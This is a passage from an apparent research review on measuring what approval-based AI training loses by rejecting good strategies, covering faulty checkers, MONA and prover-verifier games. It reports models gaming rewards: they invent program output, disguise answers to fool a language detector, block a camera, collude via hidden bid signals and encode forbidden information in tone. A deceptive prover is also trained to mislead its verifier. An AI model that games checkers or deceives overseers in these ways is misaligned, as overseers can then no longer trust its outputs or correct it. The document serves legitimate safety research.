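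$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat F)=\sum_i g_i^2\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right)$$

The variance depends on the squares of the gains, so a single very large gain can account for nearly all of it. For a fixed average number of trials, the variance is lowest when each $p_i$ is proportional to $g_i$, at least until some of these probabilities reach 100%. Nobody knows the gains in advance, but a rough forecast is enough to help. It could come from a quick simulation, an overseer with a different background, or the agent's own prediction.

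Suppose a forecast picks out 100 of the 1,000 refusals as promising. The researcher gives each of those a 30% chance of a trial and spreads the other 20 trials over the remaining 900. If the 5,000-point strategy is among the promising ones, the chance of finding it rises from 5% to 30%, and its weight falls from 20 to about 3.3. The standard deviation it adds to the estimate drops from about 21,800 points to 7,600. Trying all 100 would remove that uncertainty. But if the forecast misses the strategy, the chance of finding it falls to about 2%, and its weight rises to 45. Forecasts probably miss the strangest good ideas most often, so some trials should always go to cases the forecast rates as unpromising.

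Reward hacks will also score well in a forecast based on reward. The researcher therefore needs to examine how each apparently successful strategy gets its reward before counting its rejection as a loss.

Rare gains matter less in tasks that limit what one strategy can be worth. A chess move can raise the chance of winning by at most 100 percentage points, so one overlooked move in 1,000 refusals changes the average loss per refusal by at most 0.1 percentage points. Scientific research has no such limit, so a small random trial can estimate the common losses but can't set an upper limit on the total loss.

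### Comparing lenient and strict overseers

A researcher can sometimes avoid trials by using disagreements between overseers. A strategy that one overseer would have rejected may have gone to a more lenient one who approved it. If strategies are assigned to overseers at random, the two overseers see similar strategies, so a difference in results reflects their decisions.

The best-known use of this idea concerns bail. A judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can commit another crime. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicted each defendant's risk. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others.

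Lakkaraju and colleagues call the basic comparison "contraction". Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researcher takes the 90 the lenient judges released and has the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail. The remaining 80 all have known outcomes, so the researcher can compare their crime rate with that of the 80 the strict judges released. If the algorithm's group commits fewer crimes, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges, even if the judges had information that it lacked.

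In one of the study's policy simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The second result is closer to false rejection, since it implies that judges were jailing many people they could have released at little risk. Calculating it required outcomes for people who had stayed in jail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, explains that the study used the random assignment of judges to fill in those outcomes.

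Jailing someone harmless isn't always a prediction error, because judges may have other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues accounted for some of these aims and found that violent crime and racial disparities could also fall. In later work, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure includes judges who make such mistakes in either direction, so it is not a false rejection rate.

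For overseers of an AI system, the calculation can be simpler. Let $a_L$ and $a_S$ be the shares of strategies that the lenient and strict overseers accept, and let $\bar Y_L$ and $\bar Y_S$ be the average results of all the cases each one reviewed, including the fallbacks. The average gain from the strategies that only the lenient overseer accepts is

$$\frac{\bar Y_L-\bar Y_S}{a_L-a_S}$$

Suppose the lenient overseer accepts 70% of strategies and averages 41 points, while the strict one accepts 60% and averages 40.5. The extra acceptances, which are 10% of all strategies, account for the extra half point, so they were worth 5 points each on average.

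The formula assumes that the lenient overseer would accept everything the strict one accepts, and that the two affect results only by accepting or refusing. If one of them also gave better advice, that would make the comparison invalid. The formula also requires a lot of data. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10 points, each overseer would have to review about 12,000 cases to estimate those 5 points to within 2.5.

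AI overseers make this easier. D'Amour points out that an AI system can be run again on old cases, whereas nobody can replay a human decision to see what the same person would have decided under other conditions. A researcher could run a strict and a lenient version of a model judge on the same strategies and see which ones they disagree about. If the lenient version made the live decisions, the results of those strategies are already on record.

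Comparisons between existing overseers cannot measure the value of strategies that every overseer refuses. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova make this point in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). Statistical corrections usually require every case to have some chance of an observed outcome, and the cases that experts find easy to refuse have none. This seriously limits how well such comparisons can measure the loss from approval-based training, because a strategy that baffles one expert may well baffle them all. Random trials can measure the value of these strategies.

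Without trials, a researcher can only put bounds on the loss. Suppose a new overseer would accept 200 of the strategies that the current one refused, and each could be between 40 points worse and 10 points better than its fallback. Switching overseers could then change the total by between −8,000 and +2,000 points. In the loan example, D'Amour shows that the width of the bounds is proportional to the share of cases that the officers refused and the new system would approve, so the records are least informative about the systems that would depart most from past refusals. Combining results from two groups of officers who were assigned applications at random can narrow the bounds.

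### Learning from overridden recommendations

Hiring provides another kind of evidence, because an applicant a manager passes over may get the job later. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they wanted.

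For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left unhired. They calculated the exception rate by dividing the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of hires. For example, a manager who hires four greens and one yellow from a pool of ten greens and ten yellows makes six exceptions, because six greens were left unhired. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so the exception rate is 6/50, or 12%. The average across nearly 3,700 applicant pools was 22%.

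Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations made worse hires, which should not have happened if they overrode the test only when they knew better. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying in the job 6–7% less time. These firms valued longer stays because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were spent in paid training. The managers did not seem to be trading longer stays for productivity, because the researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour where they could measure it.

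The applicants who were passed over and hired later come closest to showing the value of a rejected option. Once hired, greens whom a manager had passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate was too noisy to rule out no difference.

Managers did not make exceptions at random, so other causes could explain part of the pattern. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The main result held when the researchers limited the analysis to pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this error was less likely. Applicants hired on a second chance may also differ from those who were never hired. The researchers found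 no link between the delay in hiring and worker quality, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

In AI training, a second judge or a program that predicts how strategies turn out could play the same role as the job test. Researchers could look for strategies that this judge or program rated well but an overseer rejected, and that someone accepted later, perhaps after the agent resubmitted them. They could then compare their results with those of the strategies accepted in their place.

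It is unclear how far the hiring result applies to oversight. The test's designers based it on the performance of earlier workers in similar jobs, but an unfamiliar strategy may have no such history. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in complex work. An overseer who overrides a rating may have spotted a hack that the rating doesn't reflect, and the hiring study has no equivalent. Given these differences, the finding is a good reason to check whether overrides improve results, but it isn't enough to assume that they don't.

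### Keeping trial results out of the reward

If a researcher finds that a refused strategy works, rewarding the agent for it would undo the protection, which relies on approval not depending on an action's outcome.

The weighting makes this easy to see. Suppose a developer tries a share $p$ of the refused actions and adds each result, divided by $p$, to the reward. An action with outcome $y$ then earns, on average,

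$$p\times\frac{y}{p}+(1-p)\times0=y$$

This is the full outcome-based reward. Trying only 5% of the refusals makes training noisier, but a reward hack still earns as much on average as if the developer had tried them all. Leaving out the weight cuts the hack's average reward to a twentieth of that, which may still be enough for the agent to learn it.

Basing approval on another party's actions does not solve the problem. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a fixed model's loan decisions, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed model's decisions followed that tone.

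Results can also affect the reward indirectly. An overseer who sees a strategy succeed without understanding it may approve a similar one later without understanding that one either. Training an approval model on trial results can have the same effect. To study imperfect overseers, Heath built a learned overseer whose approval was the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking. Developers could subtract a hacking score in the same way, but this would help only against kinds of hack that someone had recognised in the training data.

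The safest arrangement is to run the trials on a separate copy of the agent, give the developers only the totals, and withhold all results from the overseer and the training process. Developers who repeatedly replace their overseer with whichever one shows the smallest loss are still selecting on outcomes, though far more slowly than training does. If the trials mistake a hack for a good strategy, an overseer who correctly rejects it will look too strict, and the developers may choose one who accepts the hack.

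## Measuring what rejection does to a trained model

Trials can estimate the value of the strategies an overseer rejected, but a rejection during training also makes the system less likely to propose similar strategies again. The same false rejection rate can therefore have almost no effect or eliminate much of the gain from training, depending largely on whether the rejections are random or repeatedly affect the same strategies.

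### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose an overseer approves or rejects each attempt at a task, and training pays a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate and $b$ the false rejection rate. A correct attempt earns $1-b$ on average, and an incorrect one earns $a$. If $r^*$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, the expected reward is

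$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=a+(1-a-b)\,r^*$$

With $a=10\%$ and $b=20\%$, correct attempts earn 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.1. Training still pushes the system towards correct attempts, but less strongly than if the difference were a full point. If $a+b$ exceeded 100%, incorrect attempts would earn more and training would make the system worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this affects a common way of training language models, in which the model makes several attempts at a question and each attempt's reward counts relative to the others. Let $p$ be the share of incorrect attempts, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards, and $k=1-a-b$. In the simplest version of their model,

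$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{k}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

As long as $k$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero. Errors only change how many steps this takes, and halving $k$ roughly doubles that number.

False rejections also slow learning late in training. When nearly every attempt is correct and earns the same reward, $\sigma(p)$ becomes small, and dividing by it keeps learning from slowing too quickly. False rejections keep the rewards varied, so $\sigma(p)$ stays larger and dividing by it no longer helps in this way. Cutting the remaining mistakes to a tenth then multiplies the number of training steps needed by about ten, compared with about three when there are no false rejections.

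In the same model, training cannot teach a strategy that the untrained system never tries, however good the overseer is. When several strategies are correct, the one that was most common at the start crowds out the others, even if the overseer approves of them all equally. So if an unusual strategy disappears during training, that does not by itself show that the overseer's rejections were responsible, because the strategy might also have disappeared under outcome-based training.

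Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on test results from basic programming problems and added random errors. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the results of every attempt at it with some probability. Reversing 20% of problems left the final score within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without errors, though the statistical uncertainty allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Errors on individual attempts did more damage. When they reversed the results of 10% of attempts, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% without errors.

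Plesner and colleagues point out that these experiments do not cover an overseer's persistent blind spots. An overseer who cannot see the point of a strategy will probably keep rejecting it for the same reason.

### Consistent errors can favour the worse strategy

Suppose a system can attempt a task with either a novel strategy that succeeds 90% of the time or a familiar one that succeeds 60% of the time. The overseer rejects every failure, but approves only 20% of the novel strategy's successes and 95% of the familiar strategy's.

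| | Novel strategy | Familiar strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 90% | 60% |
| Successes the overseer approves | 20% | 95% |
| Succeeds and wins approval | 18% | 57% |
| Succeeds and wins approval, with 20% of all successes rejected at random | 72% | 48% |

Training on this overseer's approval favours the familiar strategy, which earns reward 57% of the time, over the novel one, which earns it only 18% of the time. A system that settles on the familiar strategy succeeds 60% of the time when it could have succeeded 90% of the time, so the training gap is 30 percentage points. Rejecting 20% of successes at random would lower the reward for both strategies but leave the novel one ahead.

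The novel strategy wins only if the overseer approves more than 63% of its successes, since $0.57/0.9\approx0.63$. An overseer who rejected 30% of them would still move training in the right direction, but if approval falls below 63%, more training makes the model worse.

The overall false rejection rate would not reveal the problem. If the system initially uses the novel strategy in 1% of its attempts, the overseer rejects only about 6% of all successes, and the model of random errors would predict hardly any harm from that rate. As the system abandons the novel strategy, the overall rate falls to 5%, so the overseer seems to be improving while the loss grows. A researcher would have to measure the rejection rate separately for each kind of strategy, before the system abandons the rarer ones.

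### Experiments with faulty checkers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of consistent errors directly. They trained two small language models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because arithmetic can be checked perfectly, they could start with a perfect checker and alter it to make particular mistakes. After training, they used the perfect checker to test each model on 500 new questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

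| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common equation marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

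The consistent false rejections cost surprisingly little. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half its correct answers at random, but only 0.5 points when the checker rejected every correct answer that used the marker. It could learn to drop the marker, but could do nothing about random rejections. (Both models often used the marker when they trained with the perfect checker, so this was a real obstacle.)

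In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, almost no answers earned a reward. Then Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its scores started to rise. OLMo instead learned to add repetitive English words that caused the language-detection program to misidentify the language. The false rejections delayed learning in both models but did not stop it.

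OLMo's trick suggests that false rejection has a side effect that a loss figure would not measure. If an overseer keeps rejecting a system's good strategies, the system has an incentive to disguise them, and an overseer who rewards the disguise may be easier to fool about bad strategies too.

The models recovered because the correctness of their answers didn't depend on what the checker rejected. For example, a sum written in Chinese is just as correct. The same may hold for an unfamiliar strategy if the agent can get the same result in a way the overseer understands, such as by replacing obscure code with a longer, clearer version that runs equally fast. In that case, rejection only causes a delay. But sometimes a strategy works because of its unfamiliar part, as may have been true of move 37. If no approved strategy works as well, the system ends up with a worse one, as in the two-strategy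 example.

Egashira and colleagues argue that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, training on that subject cannot get beyond a plateau. They did not test this case, but the reasoning is straightforward. Training compares attempts at the same question, and if every attempt earns zero, none scores better than the others. Skills learned in other subjects might still carry over.

False acceptances did far more damage than false rejections in these experiments. With "Certainly", both models learned to open with the word and mostly still reasoned properly, but they stopped improving once nearly every answer earned a reward. With "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and then invent its output. Because the outcomes differed this much, an error rate measured before training is a poor guide. Repeated runs and a larger model gave the same general pattern.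 The experiments do not show that false rejections are usually harmless, because arithmetic offers many acceptable ways to write the one right answer.

When the models trained on the perfect checker once every ten steps, most of the plateaus became delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect checker every second step. Approval-based training can't use this remedy, because its reward must not depend on real outcomes.

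### What real checkers cost

Real checkers make errors that their developers did not choose. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and their effects on training. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the system being trained can learn to trigger its mistakes. Accounting for the type of error resolves most of the apparent disagreements between studies.

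The review includes one measurement of ordinary false rejection. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that an automatic maths checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation. A model trained with that checker reached an average score of 51.82, and repairing the false rejections raised this to 54.46. The loss of 2.6 points is modest for so many mistakes, but 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, and the share of all correct answers that were rejected could have been much lower. The wrongly rejected answers were also unfamiliar only in how they looked, so accepting them didn't require understanding a new idea.

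A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor predictor of its value in training. Gupta and Joshi describe one checker that was far more accurate than the standard alternative but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Estimating the training gap from an overseer's rejection rate on proofs or chess moves is therefore risky.

Plesner and colleagues come closer to comparing approval with outcomes. In two of their runs, a language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests, and that prediction served as the training reward. The ordinary runs used the actual test results. The untrained model scored 48.7%, and training on actual results raised its best score to 90.0%.

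| Source of reward | Best score | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| Actual test results | 90.0% | 100% |
| Predictions by a model with 30 billion parameters | 87.1% | 93% |
| Predictions by a model with 4 billion parameters | 70.4% | 53% |

The larger judge kept nearly all of the improvement, and the smaller one kept about half. This is encouraging for approval, because a decent forecaster could replace the real result while losing little of the improvement. But each judge had only one run, and the problems were basic ones that the usual solution handles well, so an unfamiliar strategy could have added little. The scores also don't separate false rejections from false acceptances, and most of the smaller judge's shortfall may have come from approving bad programs.

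### Telling a delay from a lasting loss

If approval only slows learning, a system will still be behind when training ends, and the measured gap will look the same as a permanent one. The programming experiments by Rad and colleagues show this problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, when $k$ was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with no errors. The theory predicts that all three would eventually reach the same score, but the runs ended well before that.

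*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) offers a way to separate the two. It fits an S-shaped curve to a model's score as the amount of computing power $C$ grows:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the level the score approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A pure delay raises $C_{\text{mid}}$ or lowers $B$ without changing $A$, while a lasting loss lowers $A$.

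Suppose all systems start at 40 points and $B=1$. Outcome-based training has $A=80$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=100$. One overseer makes learning four times as slow, and another lowers the final level to 65.

| Training | Score at $C=400$ | Score at $C=4{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| On outcomes | 72.0 | 79.0 |
| On approval, delayed | 60.0 | 76.4 |
| On approval, lower final level | 60.0 | 64.4 |

At the smaller budget, each overseer produces a training gap of 12 points. With ten times as much compute, the gap shrinks to 2.7 points for one overseer and grows to 14.6 for the other.

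The final level is hard to estimate from short runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the curve usually flattens only late in training, far beyond what most researchers can afford. Its own extrapolations were highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computing used for the fit, but varied more in coding and planning. A researcher with a modest budget should therefore report the gap at several points during training and be cautious about predicting its final size. A shrinking gap suggests that rejection delays learning, while a gap that is still growing when the run stops may mean that rejection lowers the final level.

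More computing does not always let a delayed model catch up. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. According to the theory, training under that penalty settles at a level that depends on $k$, so even random errors can leave a lasting loss.

### What the MONA experiments measured

The faulty-checker experiments involved single answers, but MONA, the approval-based method that withholds credit for later rewards, is meant for multi-step tasks. The only detailed experiments on MONA come from Farquhar and colleagues and one follow-up.

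The researchers ran each method ten times on their programming task, in which an agent writes tests and then code to pass them. Another language model supplied the approval for the test-writing step by scoring each test for validity and correctness. The agent was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it explored and learned.

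Both agents improved similarly for the first few hundred training steps. By about step 500, the agent with ordinary training was repeating a single trivial test ten times. Given a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list, and differences like this put it ahead on the hidden tests. Both agents had tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

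The researchers ran a more systematic test in Camera Dropbox, the small grid where an agent can block a camera to score twice. They varied the planning horizon, meaning the number of steps whose real rewards count towards an action, from 1 (MONA) to the length of the game (ordinary reinforcement learning). They also varied the quality of the approval, starting with the true value of each situation for an agent that behaves as intended and then adding increasing amounts of random noise.

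With perfect approval, a horizon of 1 was enough for the agent to push in one box and stop. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. With noisier approval, agents with short horizons failed at the task more often, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues found a horizon that gave strong performance without any hacking.

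This is a rare measurement of how an overseer's mistakes reduce performance with everything else held fixed. At a horizon of 1, the difference in performance between perfect and noisy approval is entirely the overseer's part of the training gap. However, the noise affected ordinary and unusual actions alike. An overseer who misjudged only the unusual actions could make far fewer mistakes and still block the best plan.

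Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. A bad enough overseer can apparently be worse than none, at least when real rewards a few steps ahead can guide the agent.

In a further test, the researchers made the camera harder to block, so that the hack needed one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. A developer could therefore lengthen the horizon to recover some good strategies, since any plan that pays off within the horizon needs no approval. But the developer would have to know how many steps the shortest dangerous hack would take, which nobody knows in practice.

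A longer horizon does not always improve performance. The paper gives a constructed example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The first agent happens to take the better path, while the second pursues a reward that leads to a worse outcome. Researchers should therefore test a range of horizons, not only the two extremes.

In Camera Dropbox, MONA training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, removed that habit and taught the intended behaviour. The agent had already found the hack, so the change came from the reward and not from a lack of exploration. Consistent false rejection by an overseer would presumably also remove a good strategy, even one the agent had already mastered.

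None of these experiments can show how much approval loses, because the tasks were built around reward hacks. In the programming task, the honest approach was to write sensible tests and correct code, which the overseer could easily follow. In Camera Dropbox, it was to push one box into a hole. Neither task offered a legitimate strategy that was both surprising and better, so approval raised the true score by preventing reward hacks and lost almost nothing. The loan task has the same limitation, because ordinary training gained its extra reward from information the agent was supposed to ignore.

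Farquhar and colleagues also report a setting where the hack never took hold. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but settled into bidding normally, as they did under MONA. Neither method had an obvious advantage, since there was no hack to prevent. The researchers called the results inconclusive and thought problems with the training setup were the likely reason.

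### Learned approval and unequal training

When Heath replaced perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned predictor, intended behaviour fell from 99.9% to 11.9%. If the overseer's mistakes explained the whole drop, imperfect approval would be very damaging, even on a task this simple.

But the two runs differed in too many ways to support that reading. Heath's run had 1,536 training steps instead of about a million, used a different neural network, and rescaled the rewards. Its average true score of −0.363 suggests that the agent mostly ran out of time, since an agent that never pushed a box in would lose 0.5 points in step penalties over a full game.

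The 11.9% figure may also be partly luck. It was the best result from a learned overseer after Heath varied the kind of approval, the horizon, the amount of data and the training budget, and most configurations had only one run. On the other hand, the overseer was a very simple statistical model, and a better one might have taught the agent more.

Training with perfect approval in Heath's setup for the same 1,536 steps would help separate the causes of the shortfall. If the agent also reached only about 12%, the shortfall would come from the training budget and setup, and the learned overseer might be nearly as good as a perfect one. If it reached 90%, most of the shortfall would come from the learned overseer. Training with the learned overseer for a million steps would show whether the agent eventually learns the task, starts to hack, or stays stuck.

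### A fair comparison

To measure the loss from false rejection, researchers need tasks with legitimate solutions that surprise people. Chess endgames with very few pieces would work well. Databases hold the correct result for every such position, and some wins take long sequences of moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. The overseer would judge each move without an engine or the database. Since the rules leave nothing to hack, any lasting performance gap would be a real loss. Programming could provide a second set of tasks, such as making a routine faster while a proof checker confirms that its output stays the same.

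The researchers should first check that outcome-based training finds some of the surprising solutions. If it does not, approval will not appear to reduce performance, because neither system will have learned anything an overseer would reject.

Comparing only two kinds of training would leave the cause of a gap unclear. Five would separate the main possibilities:

| Training run | Source of reward | What it helps to show |
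|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | The result of the task | What the system can learn without approval |
| Approval-based | The overseer's forecast for each step | The training gap |
| Ideal approval | The true value of each step | The part of the gap due to short-sighted training |
| Random rejection | Ideal approval, but rejecting good steps at random as often as the overseer does | Whether it matters that the overseer keeps rejecting the same strategies |
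| Random reward | Chance | Improvement that has nothing to do with the feedback |

Gupta and Joshi describe a case where the last run would have changed the conclusion. Training one Qwen model on random rewards improved its score on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. An overseer who flipped coins would have had a retained gain of 74%. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen many of the test questions. Models from other families improved little or got worse. A fair comparison should therefore use new questions and more than one family of model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

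Every run should have the same amount of computing, number of attempts and tuning effort. Researchers should report the cost of overseers separately, because a panel of experts may cost more than the training itself. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a useful model for the rest of the design. To study programming tests that accept wrong solutions, it compared training runs at a fixed amount of computing, with a plan registered in advance. Registration matters here because a researcher who can choose the stopping point afterwards can make a delay look like a large loss or hardly any loss.

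Several runs of each kind are essential because chance alone can move the result by a point or two. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, eight runs of each kind would measure the training gap to within about 2 points. Plesner and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours for each of their runs. At that rate, eight runs of each of the five kinds would take 2,560 GPU-hours, which many university groups could afford. Tasks with many steps would take more GPU-hours.

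The final scores should come from the trusted measure, and the untrained model must take the same test under the same conditions as the trained one. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the untrained Qwen model scored 20.6% with one setting for how randomly it chose its words and 53.3% with another. The retained gain with the "Certainly" checker is 67% if measured from the first score and 34% if measured from the second.

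Researchers should also record how often each system uses the surprising solutions throughout training, and how often the overseer rejects them. Suppose a winning manoeuvre appears in 2% of games at the start, spreads to 60% under outcome-based training and under random rejection, and disappears under approval. That would be strong evidence that the overseer's consistent rejections had removed it. If it also disappeared under ideal approval, better oversight would not have preserved it.

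## Training models to satisfy weaker checkers

Several research groups have run a cheaper comparison, in which a small language model checks or teaches a larger one. The small model stands in for a person overseeing a system that is better at the task than they are. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure how much accuracy the larger model loses by having to satisfy the smaller one.

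This kind of loss can occur because the checker rejects methods that work, just as an overseer may reject a valid but unfamiliar strategy. The stronger model may also lose accuracy only because it has to write out its methods in a way the checker can follow. The second loss should be easier to avoid, since a model could solve a problem in one form and present the solution in another.

### How a prover-verifier game works

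In an interactive proof, a concept from theoretical computer science, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), machine-learning researchers have mainly used games between the two to train models to produce outputs that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied such a game to school arithmetic word problems. Their prover and verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with only about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

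The prover has two roles, and its instructions tell it which one to play. The honest prover has to write a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing. The deceptive prover has to write a wrong solution that the verifier finds convincing. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems whose answers the researchers know.
2. The verifier learns from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to score the correct ones higher.
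3. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles, on a separate set of problems, until the deceptive solutions score as high as the honest ones.
4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, both models return to their original state, and the next round begins.

Each new verifier is trained on the deceptive solutions that earlier verifiers accepted, so the deceptive prover needs more training to find another that works. Its errors also become subtler. In one late example, a solution to a question about painting rooms correctly calculates the area as 1,150 square feet, then divides it by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the customers pay for four gallons instead of three.

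Ideally, the finished pair would meet two conditions. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ to problem $x$ is correct and 0 if it is not, let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score from 0 to 1, and let $h(x)$ be the honest prover's solution. Then for every problem and every possible solution,

$$\text{completeness: } c(x,h(x))=v(x,h(x))=1,\qquad \text{soundness: } c(x,z)=0\;\Rightarrow\; v(x,z)=0$$

Completeness means the honest prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness means the verifier never accepts a wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised game, where the verifier commits first and the prover can be any function, the stable outcomes are exactly those that meet both conditions.

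Neither condition requires the verifier to accept every correct solution. A verifier that accepted only the textbook method would satisfy both, as long as the honest prover always used that method. In the ideal case, a verifier can reject any number of unfamiliar valid strategies without losing accuracy, because the honest prover always has an acceptable correct solution to offer. In practice, the prover may make more mistakes with the acceptable method than with a rejected one.

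The reward that worked best in the experiments also penalised some correct solutions. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem. The honest prover's reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if the solution is correct and } V'>0\\ -V' & \text{if it is wrong and } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A correct solution that convinces the verifier less than average earns −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.3 above average earns −0.3. The prover can lose more for a right answer that the verifier cannot follow than for a fairly convincing wrong one. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for every wrong answer. Training went worse with this reward, probably because the two roles quickly settled into different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without looking for errors.

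### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover by rewarding only correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. In 15,983 judgements, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the correctness-only prover. At the end of the game, the honest prover's solutions were as easy to check as the untrained model's and more often correct.

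The honest prover was still less accurate than the correctness-only one, at about 60% compared with 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues called this shortfall a legibility tax, a term from an earlier essay by their coauthor Jan Leike. If the untrained prover scored 40%, the game kept half of the improvement that correctness-only training produced. If it scored 50%, the game kept a third.

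Probably little of this tax comes from rejecting clever methods, because school arithmetic offers few of them. The only useful habit the verifier may have discouraged is solving each problem several ways, which could raise accuracy by catching mistakes but makes the solution confusing. A model could do this checking in private and then write up one clean version, but in this experiment the same text served as both the working and the proof. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their measured trade-off may be too pessimistic for this reason.

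Some of the tax may also come from the training setup. One network played both the honest and the deceptive prover, and the honest prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was also learning to give wrong answers. Training a separate deceptive prover would show how much accuracy was lost this way. The size of the tax depends on the comparison too, because the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

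The tax is not quite the training gap for approval-based training either, because the prover's reward depended on the known answers as well as the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version with the verifier's score as the only reward. The prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and the researchers ended each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, and the prover reached higher accuracy with larger verifiers before exploiting them. Accuracy collapsed in this version because the verifier accepted wrong answers, as in the worst of Egashira and colleagues' experiments with faulty checkers.

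Results were similar for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and the prover performed poorly and wrote solutions that were hard to read. For example, it gave a father's age as 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were again hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers could not rule out poor tuning at the two extremes, so these results are only weak evidence about how the loss changes as the gap between overseer and system widens.

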